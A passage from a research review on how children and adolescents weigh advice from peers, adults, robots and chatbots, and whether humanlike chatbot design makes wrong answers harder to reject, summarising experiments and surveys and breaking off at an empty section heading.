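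Adolescents may also have weaker opinions to weigh against the advice. Most of the adults in Maier and colleagues' experiment had a fair idea of how much they wanted to give before they got any advice, and they largely kept to it. A 14-year-old whose friend has just confessed to self-harm may never have faced such a decision and may have no plan. Advice could then influence the teenager much more than it influenced the donations, whether because the chatbot seems to care or because it seems to know what to do.

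## How advice-taking changes between childhood and adulthood

One view is that adolescents defer more readily than adults, in which case they would also follow more advice from other people, including bad advice. Another is that deference depends less on age than on how unsure someone is and how expert the adviser seems. Psychologists have tested how young people respond to peers, older adults and strangers, mostly by recording whether participants changed an answer or a choice. Adolescents follow advice less than young children do and are better at judging it. They follow it more than adults do in some tasks, but equally or less in others.

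### Knowing when one might be wrong

Someone who disagrees with an adviser has to decide which of them is more likely to be right. This takes metacognition, which here means judging one's own knowledge and decisions. A pupil who feels sure only when they are correct can ignore bad advice on those questions and accept help with the rest, but a pupil who feels equally sure of every answer can't use that feeling to decide when to take advice.

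*I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice* (Moses-Payne, Habicht and colleagues, 2021) tested 107 London pupils aged 8 to 9, 12 to 13 and 16 to 17. In a computer game, 68 aliens of two colours appeared for three-quarters of a second. Pupils said which colour was more common and rated how sure they were. In half of the 80 main rounds, a "space advisor" then recommended an answer, and pupils could change theirs. The game adjusted its difficulty so that each age group was right about 70% of the time, and the adviser was also right 70% of the time.

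With these figures, a pupil and the adviser would disagree in about 17 of the 40 rounds with advice, and each would be right in about half of those. A pupil who always adopted the adviser's answer would therefore be no more accurate than one who never did. Only pupils with some sense of when they were wrong could gain from the advice.

The youngest pupils followed the adviser most, and about as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right. The 12- to 13-year-olds and the 16- to 17-year-olds followed it less, by about half a standard deviation, and were better at telling good advice from bad. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. These two older groups did not differ reliably on any of the three measures, so most of the improvement on this task seems to happen by the start of the teens. The 12- to 13-year-olds were the most confident group, although they were no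 more accurate than the others.

Moses-Payne and colleagues conclude that better metacognition fully explains why the adolescents used advice better, but their figures support a weaker claim. The route through metacognition accounts for 0.06 of a total age effect of 0.21, less than a third. They call the explanation full because the remaining 0.15 was not statistically significant, but they had not chosen the sample size for this analysis. The age difference in discrimination was only just significant (p = 0.037). The study is fairly good evidence that adolescents take advice differently from young children, but weaker evidence about the reason, and it included no adults.

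### Adolescents compared with adults

When Indian pupils aged 11 to 15 estimated numbers of animals, they moved nearly halfway towards other people's estimates. Molleman and colleagues point out that adults in earlier studies typically moved only 30% to 35% of the way. However, most of those adults lived in Western countries and did different tasks, so the gap may be due to culture as well as age. Among the Indian pupils, the average adjustment did not change reliably with age, but the odds of copying an estimate outright fell by about a third with each extra year.

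*Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* (2025) compares adolescents and adults directly. One task varied how sure participants could be of their own answer and how confident a peer seemed. Adolescents and adults did not differ reliably in how much they used the peer's answer (averages of 0.36 and 0.39). About half an hour later, the same people did a similar task without this information, and adolescents relied on others more than adults did (0.38 against 0.31).

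The researchers suggest that adolescents normally use other people's answers more than adults do, and that information about the peer's certainty reduced this tendency. But on average, adolescents used the peer's answers almost equally in both tasks, while adults used them less without that information. Perhaps only adults became more wary when they couldn't tell how sure the peer was.

The clearest sign that adolescents are more susceptible to influence than adults comes from ratings of risk. Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, asked 563 people, from late childhood to adulthood, how risky everyday situations were. Participants then saw ratings that supposedly came from teenagers or adults, and rated the situations again. People of all ages moved towards the ratings they saw, but older participants moved less.

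Lack of experience may explain part of this. According to *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence* (2025), young people become more sure of their own choices as they get older, and how unsure they are affects how easily others influence them. If inexperience does play a part, a 13-year-old may defer because a question is new to them, and an adult facing an equally new question might do the same. The researchers did not ask participants how much they thought the adviser knew, so some may have assumed that the adviser knew more.

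### Peers and older adults

*Consider the Source* (Lourenco, Decker and colleagues, 2015) did not find that adolescents listen to their peers and ignore their elders, although the researchers had expected this result. In the study, 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 25 adults aged 18 to 30 played a game with four pairs of treasure chests. In each pair, one chest paid out more often than the other, and players could learn which by trying them. A peer gave advice on one pair, and an adult who looked about 43 gave advice on another. Both recommended the worse chest, which paid out 30% of the time, compared with 70% for the better one.

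At first, participants followed the advice about three-quarters of the time, whoever gave it. After 60 tries with each pair of chests, both age groups had learned to choose the better one more often than not. In a later test with new pairings and no feedback, the peer's advice no longer had a measurable effect. But participants still chose the chest the older adult had recommended about 8 percentage points more often than an equally poor chest that nobody had recommended. This preference did not differ between adolescents and adults.

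Afterwards, 35 of 40 participants said they had come to doubt both advisers. Advice can therefore still affect people's choices after they have stopped believing it, which is another reason not to rely on ratings of trust. The effect was small, though, and the study was too small to reliably detect an age difference below about 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers also excluded 5 adolescents and 2 adults who had learned the game poorly, which may have made the two groups look more alike.

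Lourenco and colleagues also describe an earlier study that used a similar game, but in which the advice appeared on the screen with no person attached to it. Children and adolescents learned from their own results and showed no lasting bias towards the advice, whereas adults in other studies of this type did. Adolescents may therefore need to see advice as coming from a person before it has a lasting influence on them, which would favour the first view. This is weak evidence, however, because the comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in difficulty.

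Whether peers or adults have more influence also depends on age and topic. In the 2015 study of risk ratings, Knoll and colleagues found that most age groups moved further towards adults' ratings than towards teenagers', and only young adolescents did the reverse. In the estimation task with Indian pupils, which had a correct answer, adults had slightly more influence than peers.

Slagter, van Duijvenvoorde and van den Bos (2025), in *The Social Sources Adolescents Consult for Daily Life Choices*, asked 748 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 19 whose decision they would want to know before making choices such as whether to accept drugs, donate to charity or take extra classes. Pupils could name only classmates. Between 71% and 85% of those they named were friends, depending on the topic. They also favoured classmates they would trust with a secret. Being smart mattered less, but for decisions about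 school it mattered more to older pupils than to younger ones.

These choices were hypothetical, and pupils never learned what their classmates had decided, so the study measures whom adolescents would consult, not whom they would follow. Slagter and colleagues also cite a study in which adolescents mostly asked their parents about school, money and careers, and their peers about dating, clothes and alcohol.

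### Risky advice, safe advice and emotion

Adolescents also respond differently to encouragement than to caution. Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, had 40 adolescents aged 11 to 18 and 24 adults aged 20 to 38 play a wheel-of-fortune game. In the high-risk rounds, players chose between a 10% chance of 900 points and a 90% chance of 100 points. They played some rounds in private. In others, three fictitious peers of their own age and sex watched them or recommended an option. The table shows how often players chose the riskier option.

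| High-risk rounds | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 40% | 26% |
| Watched by peers | 46% | 16% |
| Peers recommended the risky option | 73% | 91% |
| Peers recommended the safe option | 31% | 9% |

After risky advice, adolescents moved 56% of the way from their average rate of risky choices in private to choosing the risky option every time, while adults moved 88%. After safe advice, adolescents moved only 22% of the way to never choosing the risky option, while adults moved 66%. On average, then, adolescents largely ignored safe advice rather than defying it. In rounds with lower risks, the two age groups responded to advice about equally.

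Adults followed the advice more in both directions, which counts against the claim that adolescents are more deferential. But both options were worth 90 points on average, so neither recommendation was bad advice and the experiment does not measure overreliance. The age difference may also be partly an artefact. The researchers excluded four adults who doubted that the peers were real, but they could not do the same for adolescents, most of whom never returned for the final questionnaire. Adolescents who shared that doubt would have had less reason to follow the advice.

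However, disbelief would not easily explain why risky advice worked better than safe advice. A more recent study of adolescents, *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* (2026), found a similar imbalance. Players chose how many cards to turn over, with each extra card adding risk, then saw a classmate's choice and could change their own. They responded to a more cautious classmate by taking even more risk in 33% of cases, but responded to a more daring one by taking even less risk in only 11%. Their strategies were similar whether the classmate was a friend or someone popular.

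Ratings of risk show a different pattern. *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* (Knoll, Leung and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 590 people aged 8 to 59. Younger participants were swayed more by teenagers than by adults only when the teenagers rated a situation as more dangerous than the participants had. One explanation is that a person gives up nothing by calling something dangerous, whereas a cautious choice in a game means giving up the chance of a big prize. A teenager might therefore accept a friend's warning that a drug is dangerous and still take the drug.

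All these participants were probably fairly calm, but a teenager who asks for help at midnight may not be. The theory that responses to reward mature before self-control, which *Are Mid-Adolescents Prone to Risky Decisions?* also describes, suggests that such a teenager would weigh advice less well. The evidence is mixed, however. Adolescents take more risks than adults in everyday life, but laboratory experiments do not consistently show this (Rosenbaum, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2021, *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?*).

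Few experiments on advice vary how threatened adolescents feel. Farooq, Rutland and McGuire (2025) came close in *The Role of Harm, Misinformer Age, and Information Scrutiny*, which asked British pupils aged 14 to 17 to imagine a new variant of Covid-19. Some read that the variant could make teenagers ill, and others that it was less likely to affect them. All then saw a group-chat message, from either a friend of their own age or an adult family friend, that falsely said the variant spread less easily through the air.

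The threat made pupils trust the sender more (3.97 against 3.37 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had expected it to make them more careful. Trust in the message itself was low in both groups and did not differ reliably. It also did not matter whether the sender was a peer or an adult. Farooq and colleagues suggest that people become more trusting in a crisis because they need information. If that is right, a frightened teenager may be readier to trust a chatbot, whatever its manner. However, the pupils only imagined a threat and rated a message, and did not have to act on it. The final sample of 131 also excludes more than a third of participants, who failed checks on whether they had understood the scenario.

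### Judging text on a screen

An adviser in the same room gives more clues about how far to trust them than a web page does. Children are good at judging how much the people around them know, according to the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Why Children Are Susceptible to Online Misinformation* (2024), but this skill helps little when they can't see who wrote a text. They can then mistake professional-looking formatting for a sign of reliability.

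Brown and Gummerum (2025), in *Trust issues*, tested selective trust in web pages among 153 pupils aged 11 to 16 and 222 older adolescents aged 16 to 20. Each participant read two pairs of pages about science. In one pair, one page contained four spelling or typing mistakes, and in the other, one page contained four mistakes of fact or logic. Participants then answered four questions about each pair, to which the two pages gave conflicting answers. They scored a point for each answer taken from the accurate page, so someone choosing pages at random would average 2 out of 4 for each pair.

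Only the older group did reliably better than chance, and only when the mistakes were about facts. Even then, they relied on the accurate page for roughly six answers in ten (an average score of about 2.4 to 2.6). When the researchers later asked participants to click on the factual mistakes, roughly half of the younger group and over a third of the older group found none. More than 60% of participants did not mention accuracy when explaining their choice of page. Many mentioned the page's appearance or how easy it was to read.

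Brown and Gummerum also gave some participants practice with feedback at telling true headlines from false ones before they read the pages. This did not reliably improve their selective trust. A general reminder to think about accuracy may not help someone much if they cannot see what is wrong with a text.

The age groups differed in more than age. Many of the older participants were students at the University of Warwick, a selective group, while the younger ones came from ordinary secondary schools and read slightly simpler pages. The pages in each pair also differed in layout and content, so some participants may have preferred the look of one.

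Even so, the results give reason for concern about chatbots. Brown and Gummerum adapted their test from an earlier one in which children aged 8 to 10 avoided pages with spelling mistakes but not pages with factual mistakes. Chatbots rarely misspell words, so nearly all their mistakes are factual ones, which are harder to spot. A wrong answer looks as careful as a correct one, so a teenager who judges by appearance would have no reason to doubt it.

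Ma, Sultan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the impact of misinformation on adolescents* that social influence, emotional manipulation and cognitive biases can all make adolescents more vulnerable to misinformation, but that the changes of adolescence also give them opportunities to become resilient. This theoretical article proposes a research programme and does not test how adolescents and adults respond to the same false claim.

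Universiteit Leiden's *How adolescents can become resilient to digital misinformation* (2025) reports that adolescents often rely on familiarity, so a claim can seem true because they have seen it many times. They are also drawn to positive and inspiring content, which may protect them from scare stories but leave them open to misleading wellness advice. Their sensitivity to peers can help them if their friends value accuracy. If an encouraging chatbot repeats mistaken dieting advice every evening, adolescents might find the advice more convincing because it is both familiar and positive.

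Adolescents also get better at some of the skills needed to judge a source. Ma, Westhoff and van Duijvenvoorde (2022), in *Uncertainty about others’ trustworthiness increases during adolescence and guides social information sampling*, studied 157 people aged 10 to 24 who could gather information about peers before deciding whether to trust them. Between ages 10 and 16, participants relied less and less on their initial assumptions and more on what they had found out. This is sensible when the evidence is relevant, but weeks of pleasant conversation with a chatbot are poor evidence that it is right about medicines.

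*Trust under development* found that the Italian adolescents who were most wary of what other people told them also tended to have poorer relationships and more emotional difficulties. The study can't establish which came first, but it suggests that wariness can be a sign of trouble as well as of good judgement.

### A chatbot as a peer, an adult or an expert

In the experiments, how far adolescents follow advice depends on the adviser, the topic, how sure they are of their own answer and perhaps how they feel at the time. The results do not show that adolescents are generally gullible. Because the adviser matters, the predictions for a chatbot depend on whom an adolescent thinks it resembles.

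A chatbot with a relational style sounds most like a friend. If adolescents treated it as one, they would probably consult it on many subjects, since friends were the Dutch pupils' first choice for every type of decision. Those pupils also favoured classmates with whom they would share a secret, and many young people already tell chatbots their secrets. But they might not follow all of its advice. Adolescents largely ignored cautious advice from peers, so a friend-like chatbot might struggle to talk a 15-year-old out of doing something exciting and dangerous. It might have more success in encouraging the risk. That would be a problem for supporters of warmth, who hope that young people will act on a caring chatbot's good advice, and it would give critics a specific reason to fear bad advice.

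If a chatbot seemed more like an older adult, its influence should be greatest on questions of fact. That influence might also continue after the user stops trusting it. In the treasure-chest game, the older adult's advice still affected choices after most participants had begun to doubt it. Similarly, a pupil who has caught a chatbot making mistakes in chemistry, and says they no longer trust it, might still favour its answers.

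Lourenco and colleagues suggest that expertise could explain the older adult's influence, but they did not ask participants how knowledgeable each adviser seemed. If adolescents see a chatbot as an expert, they would probably follow its advice on homework and medicines whether it is warm or cold, and trust it less about a quarrel with a friend. They would probably also defer more when they are unsure, as teenagers asking about a dose usually are. These predictions are close to those of the second view.

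A chatbot can combine these roles, talking like a close friend and explaining a drug interaction like a pharmacist in the same reply. None of the advisers in these experiments combined them. The peers in the gambling game were strangers who knew no more about the odds than the players did, and the older adult in the treasure-chest game was a photograph with a short message.

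## How children and teenagers judge machines as sources

The first two views lead to different predictions about machines. If children defer to a machine because it seems human, they should accept more of what it says when it looks or talks like a person, and perhaps forgive more of its mistakes. If they defer because a source seems competent, they should follow whichever source has been right before, whatever it looks or sounds like. Psychologists have tested these predictions mainly on children under ten, using small robots and voice assistants, and have often recorded what the children did. Research on teenagers and chatbots instead relies mostly on questionnaires and interviews.

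### The selective trust task

Many of the experiments with young children use the selective trust task. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic version, in which both sources are people:

1. Two people name objects that the child already knows. One gets every name right, and the other gets every name wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe.
2. Both then name an object the child has never seen. One calls it a "modi" and the other a "toma".
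3. The child says what the object is called.

A child can't tell whether a made-up word is right, so accepting it is almost entirely deference to the speaker. Preschool children usually choose the word from the accurate speaker, which is called selective trust.

In another version, each child meets only one source, accurate or inaccurate, and then accepts or rejects the new words it teaches. This tests whether a child will reject an inaccurate source when no better one is available, which is closer to the position of a teenager alone with a chatbot.

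### Mistakes by machines and by people

In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) used the one-source version with 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. The source was either a woman or Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that the woman copied the robot's movements, and that an experimenter sat beside the child to ask the questions so that the child would feel less pressure to agree with the source.

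Children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. When the source had made mistakes, children under about four and a half were more willing to accept new words from the human than from the robot. Older children distrusted both about equally.

Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, studied 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of just over four. Each child learned words from a voice assistant, a robot or a human that was either accurate or inaccurate. Children trusted the voice assistant and the robot only if they had been accurate, but generally trusted the human even if the human had been inaccurate.

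Very young children therefore seem to forgive people for mistakes that they hold against machines. On the first view, they might also forgive a machine if it seemed human enough. Nao has a face, arms and a somewhat humanlike voice, but very young children in the Singapore experiment did not forgive its mistakes as they forgave a person's. By the age of five, children in that experiment no longer favoured the human either.

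Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested appearance more directly in *People Do Not Always Know Best*. Canadian children aged 3 and 5 chose between an accurate robot and an inaccurate human. The 3-year-olds accepted words from both equally, while the 5-year-olds preferred the robot's words, even though they knew it was mechanical inside. The results were the same when other children met Cozmo, a robot that does not look human. In a later poster, *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) report that 5-year-olds also followed accurate robots that communicated without speech and showed few signs of acting on their own.

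These results favour the second view. They show that children will follow an accurate source even if it lacks a humanlike body. But the robot in Baumann and colleagues' experiments was always right, so the results don't show whether a humanlike body would make children more forgiving of an inaccurate source.

Children may also judge a machine's mistakes differently from a person's. In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a human and a robot naming objects. The children preferred whichever had been accurate, and leaned towards the robot when both had been accurate. When asked which did things on purpose, they tended to choose an unreliable human but not an unreliable robot. Their liking for the robot was much stronger than their tendency to trust its words over the human's, so a child may enjoy a machine's company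 without believing everything it says.

The clearest support for the first view at this age comes from the trust game described earlier, although it involves no advice. In *Appearance, Behaviour, and Emotion*, Li, Mao and colleagues let children aged 4 to 6 decide how many of four gold coins to give to a human or a robot. Children gave more coins to robots that were more humanlike. Facial expressions of emotion had the strongest effect, followed by movement and then appearance. Adults in the six-country experiment, however, gave no more to a humanlike chatbot than to a plain one. Young children may respond more to emotional cues than adults do, or a smiling face may build more trust than a friendly sentence.

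Children can also follow a robot as readily as a person without thinking of it as a person. In Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), *Shall I Trust You?*, 94 Italian children aged 3 to 9 played a guessing game with either a woman or the robot Nao. The partner always guessed first which of two boxes hid a doll, and the researchers counted how many rounds passed before the child copied the partner's guess three times in a row. Children thought the robot had far less of a mind than the woman, but overall they copied the two about equally. The 3-year-olds tended to trust the human more, and the 7-year-olds the robot.

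### Robots with a "mind" or a "heart"

Adults who attribute more intelligence to ChatGPT take more of its advice, but that correlation can't show causation. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, came closer to testing the cause by telling American children aged 6 to 9 what kind of mind a robot had. The four robots were identical Nao robots in different colours. The "Mind" robot could remember things and make choices, the "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, the "Body" robot could feel hunger and pain, and the fourth could do none of these things.

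In the second of three studies, the experimenter told 96 children what each robot could and could not do, and checked that they had understood. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Question | Mind | Heart | Body | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How nice is it? | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| How smart is it? | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
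| Would you like to be its friend? | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |

Children found a robot nicer if it was said to have feelings, and were keener to learn from it if it was said to be intelligent. They also rated the Heart robot, which was said to have feelings, as smarter than the robot with no mind, although the experimenter had just told them that the Heart robot could not understand anything. This effect weakened with age, and by age nine and a half, children no longer rated the Heart robot reliably smarter.

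In the third study, half of another 96 children heard two robots give different names to a new object and chose the name they thought was right. From about age seven and a half, they chose the Mind robot's name over the Heart robot's more often than chance, and this preference grew with age. The other half heard that the robots had given different numbers of stickers, toys or cookies to children in need, and chose which robot's gift they would match. These children showed no preference between Mind and Heart at any age.

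The result for facts is good evidence for the second view, because the robots differed only in colour and in what the experimenter said about them, and the researchers varied which robot had which colour. The result for sharing is harder to interpret, because the children did not know how much either robot had given and may have guessed. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi also cite earlier work in which children seeking moral advice preferred advisers who understood emotions to intelligent ones. A chatbot that seems to have feelings might therefore gain influence when the question is about a quarrel between friends, but not when it is about chemistry.

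### Voice assistants, peers and teachers

Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are closer to chatbots than robots are, because they answer questions and have no humanlike body. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 American children aged 4 to 6 whom they would ask about subjects such as rain and electricity. The children chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you" in one experiment, and between a voice assistant and a teacher in the other. The children then heard an explanation from each source and said which they liked.

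One of the two explanations was always circular. For example, the circular explanation might be that a light comes on because someone has turned on the switch and this gives us light, while the better one mentioned the electric circuit. For half the children the machine gave the better explanations, and for the other half the person did.

Most children preferred to ask the voice assistant, and most endorsed its explanations, whether the alternative was a child or a teacher. They rated the assistant's explanations as good even when circular, but split evenly on whether a teacher's circular explanations were good. Haber and colleagues suggest that children may judge people by the quality of their explanations but not always apply the same standard to machines.

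Such deference would be worrying, but the experiments also contain evidence against it. Children mostly endorsed the voice assistant over the teacher, but they were more likely to do so when its explanations were better. When the teacher's were better, children were evenly split on which source was better at answering science questions. Better explanations from the teacher could therefore cancel the voice assistant's advantage, but not reverse it. Six-year-olds also favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

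The comparison somewhat favored the voice assistants, because each child chose the one they knew most about, while the peer and the teacher were strangers in photographs. An experimenter read out all the explanations, so the children never heard a warm or cold machine voice. The results suggest that young children expect machines to know about science, but provide little evidence about humanlike cues.

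### Following robots that are plainly wrong

In most of these tasks, the child could not work out the right answer alone. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would follow robots when they could see that the robots were wrong, using a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Participants have the easy task of saying which of three lines is as long as a fourth, but others in the room answer first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants, all male college students, went along with the group in 32% of those rounds.

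Vollmer and colleagues replaced the group with three Nao robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop, which blinked, had individual voices and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. Of 43 British children aged 7 to 9, 21 took the test alone and 22 answered after the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, the children who took it alone got 87% of answers right, and those who answered after the robots got 75%. In the robot group, 74% of the wrong answers matched the robots' answer. About half would have matched by chance, since each round had two wrong lines to choose from.

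The published test statistic is consistent with the children giving 65 wrong answers, 48 of them the same as the robots', over the 264 rounds in which the robots were wrong. By that count, the children gave the robots' wrong answer in about 18% of those rounds. On average, a child made about three mistakes in 12 rounds with the robots, compared with about one and a half alone.

Adults did not follow the robots. Of 60 adults, 20 answered alone, 20 after three people and 20 after three robots. Those who answered after the robots did no worse than those who answered alone. Those who answered after people made more mistakes, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. By the same calculation, they gave the group's wrong answer in about 12% of rounds.

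The children's result supports the first view, because perceived competence doesn't explain well why they would repeat an answer that looks wrong. However, the experiment didn't test plain machines, such as loudspeakers, so it can't show that the robots' humanlike features caused the conformity. It also had no group of human peers for the children to follow, and Vollmer and colleagues accept that children may have deferred to the adult who brought the robots.

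A chatbot conversation also lacks much of what produces conformity in this test, because a teenager typing alone has no audience and is dealing with one machine rather than a group. Vollmer and colleagues note that people resist a group better when they write their answers privately, and that conformity falls sharply when even one member of the group disagrees.

### What teenagers report

Few studies of chatbots and teenagers have measured what teenagers choose, and the surveys are harder to interpret than they look. Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 for *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*. In that survey, 39.4% said they did not trust AI answers at all and only 4.1% trusted them entirely, yet 47.5% never checked them.

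Yap and colleagues suggest that low trust combined with little checking may reflect a gap in pupils' understanding of AI. Another possible explanation is that the roughly one in four pupils who never used generative AI also answered these questions, and many of them may have chosen "not at all" and "never". Pupils who ignore a chatbot's answer also have no reason to check it. The percentages for each year group fit only about 560 answers to the trust question, so most pupils seem to have skipped it.

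Boys in Bradford were more likely than girls to trust AI answers at least somewhat (30.9% compared with 18.9%), but they were also more likely to check them almost always (11.7% compared with 6.7%). Higher trust therefore doesn't necessarily mean careless use.

The word "trust" may also mean different things at different ages. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, had 115 Americans aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots, with settings for qualities such as confidence and openness about limits. Students aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than students aged 14 to 18 did. Some younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. Older students associated trust with a chatbot that was open about its limits.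 The two groups had only 24 and 15 members, but if the difference is real, a 12-year-old who calls a chatbot trustworthy may mean only that it does what it was built to do.

*Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* gives the most detailed account of why teenagers do or don't trust chatbots. It combines a survey of 152 pupils in Shanghai (average age 16) with interviews of 15 of them, aged 16 to 19. The pupils' average score on a 12-question trust scale was 36.2, almost exactly the neutral midpoint of 36, although the researchers describe their trust as relatively high.

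The interviews fit the second view well. Pupils mostly used chatbots for schoolwork and valued them because they were efficient and seemed objective. One said her trust did not come from how long the chatbot had accompanied her or from its "emotional value". Another thought unconditional agreement gave only short-lived comfort, because conflict is an important part of emotional life. But these pupils may be unusual, because their teachers and parents encouraged them to use AI for learning and gave them almost no guidance on other uses.

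Fourteen of the 15 had received bad answers, including invented references for essays, but few stopped using the chatbot. Many blamed the way they had asked and tried a different prompt. One said that after repeated errors she would open a new chat and rephrase the question.

Rephrasing a question is often sensible, because a clearer question can produce a better answer. But selective trust means trusting a source less when it makes mistakes. If pupils believe the chatbot would have answered correctly had they asked properly, they can blame themselves for its mistakes and keep trusting it after many wrong answers. This can happen even if they feel no warmth or friendship towards the chatbot.

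The survey gives little support to the idea that anxious teenagers turn to chatbots as substitutes for people. Social anxiety was unrelated to trust overall, and among pupils older than about sixteen and a half, the more anxious ones trusted chatbots less. The researchers looked for this age difference only after their main predictions had mostly failed, so the finding needs to be replicated. In a separate survey, *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adolescents who rated their own emotional skills higher used and trusted AI less. This fits the substitution idea better, though it could also mean that these adolescents are more critical of what they read.

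### How far the results apply to teenagers and text

Between the ages of 3 and 9, children in these experiments came to care more about whether a source was accurate or intelligent, and less about whether it was human or had feelings. According to research that Ozturk and colleagues review, older children are less likely to see machines as humanlike but more likely to trust their information. If this trend continues into adolescence, teenagers probably defer to a chatbot mainly because it seems to know the answer.

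But trust in machines does not change steadily with age, so a 14-year-old's behaviour can't be inferred from results at 7 and 30. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* reports a word-guessing game in which the older children in a group aged 4 to 7 trusted their partner less than younger children or adults did. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the children followed robots and the adults resisted them. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026) describes one study in which people aged 13 to 24 trusted voice assistants more than people aged 40 to 60 did, but most of the other studies it lists found less trust among younger adults.

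The selective trust task also gives children an advantage that teenagers rarely have with a chatbot. A four-year-old knows that a ball is not a shoe, so she can spot the unreliable source before the test begins. A teenager asking about a medicine usually can't tell which answers are wrong. In Brown and Gummerum's experiment with web pages, adolescents who spotted more errors also relied more on the accurate page, according to Simply Psychology's *Adolescents’ epistemic vigilance towards online sources*.

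Results about robots' bodies are the least useful for predicting how teenagers respond to text. We can't predict how a 15-year-old would respond to "I'm always here for you" from children's indifference to whether a robot looks like Nao or Cozmo, and none of the robots built a relationship with a child over weeks. The experiment with Mind and Heart robots is more relevant, because children formed their impression of each robot's mind from words alone, as they do in a chat. It suggests that claims of feeling would make a chatbot seem kinder without making its facts more believable. But the participants were at most nine years old, and the robots gave no advice about the children's lives.

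This research offers little support for the third view, because it hardly ever examined whether a warm machine persuades young people to ask for help or act on good advice. One 19-year-old in the Shanghai interviews had confided in a chatbot about problems with other people and found its replies formulaic and detached from her situation. Supporters of warmth could take her disappointment as a reason to make chatbots more responsive, though chatbots would not need to claim to have feelings to do that.

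## Whether humanlikeness makes bad advice harder to reject

Bad advice harms a teenager only if a chatbot gives it and the teenager follows it, and humanlike design could affect both steps. A warm manner might make users less likely to reject errors, and training a model to be warm might make it produce more of them. Suppose e is the share of a chatbot's answers that are wrong, and a is the share of those wrong answers that users accept. In 100 answers, users then accept this many errors:

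accepted errors = 100 × e × a

Experiments with users usually fix how often the chatbot gives bad advice and measure how often users follow it. Tests of models measure how often they give bad advice, without involving any users. Because the two rates multiply, a warm design that raised both could do more harm than either kind of research alone would suggest.

The first two views disagree about whether *a* rises because the chatbot seems to care about the user or because its answers look competent. Supporters of warmth could add that people may accept a correction more readily from a warm chatbot, which would help when the user is wrong.

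### Wrong answers that look right

In an early study, children often accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers even though the answers had no warmth. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, ran two workshops with 26 American middle-school girls, only ten of whom had heard of ChatGPT. The girls saw screenshots of five answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three of the answers were wrong, and the girls marked these as correct in 59% of their assessments.

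| Wrong answer | Marked correct, first workshop (14 girls) | Marked correct, second workshop (12 girls) |
|---|---|---|
| A long multiplication | 36% | 67% |
| A list of research papers | 58% | 50% |
| Steps for adding a line break to a comment | 79% | 67% |
| All three | 57% | 61% |

The girls gave reasons based on how the answers looked, such as numbered steps, specific dates and plausible titles, and some trusted the multiplication because ChatGPT had shown its working. One girl had thought there was "no chance it would get a math question wrong". Her assumption fits the second view, since she was relying on what she knew about computers and calculators.

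The working also helped some girls catch the error. In the first workshop, a few noticed something odd in it and did the sum themselves, and others followed their example. Few girls did the sum in the second workshop, where nearly twice the share accepted the answer. A teenager alone with a chatbot has no classmates whose doubts might prompt them to check.

The study was small, and its participants had joined programmes about science and technology. They were judging answers to someone else's questions and had nothing to lose by being wrong. The 59% alone doesn't show how well they told correct answers from wrong ones, because that also depends on how often they accepted correct answers. Today's chatbots rarely get a multiplication wrong, so a repeat of the study would need different errors. Rarer errors may be no easier to catch, because a pupil who has seen hundreds of correct answers has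 less reason to check the next one.

Children catch a chatbot's mistakes more easily when they can compare its answer with their own or already know the subject well. In *AI just keeps guessing* (Dangol, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved puzzles made of coloured grids and then looked at GPT-4o's attempts. Even those who could not yet read fluently quickly spotted its mistakes. The paper also cites research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars caught ChatGPT's errors on those subjects.

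Even an absurd answer may not make a pupil stop and check. Dangol and colleagues recount a newspaper story in which eighth graders researching prophets used an AI-assisted search and wrote down that Moses "got chocolate stains out of T-shirts". The pupils may have been thinking more about finishing the worksheet than about what they were writing.

Having the right information doesn't always protect people from bad advice either. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, participants reviewed standard information about medications, read an AI reply containing false claims, and then chose a medication. In the first of two studies, which had 295 participants, more serious falsehoods changed how people understood a risk.

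### Politeness and invented answers

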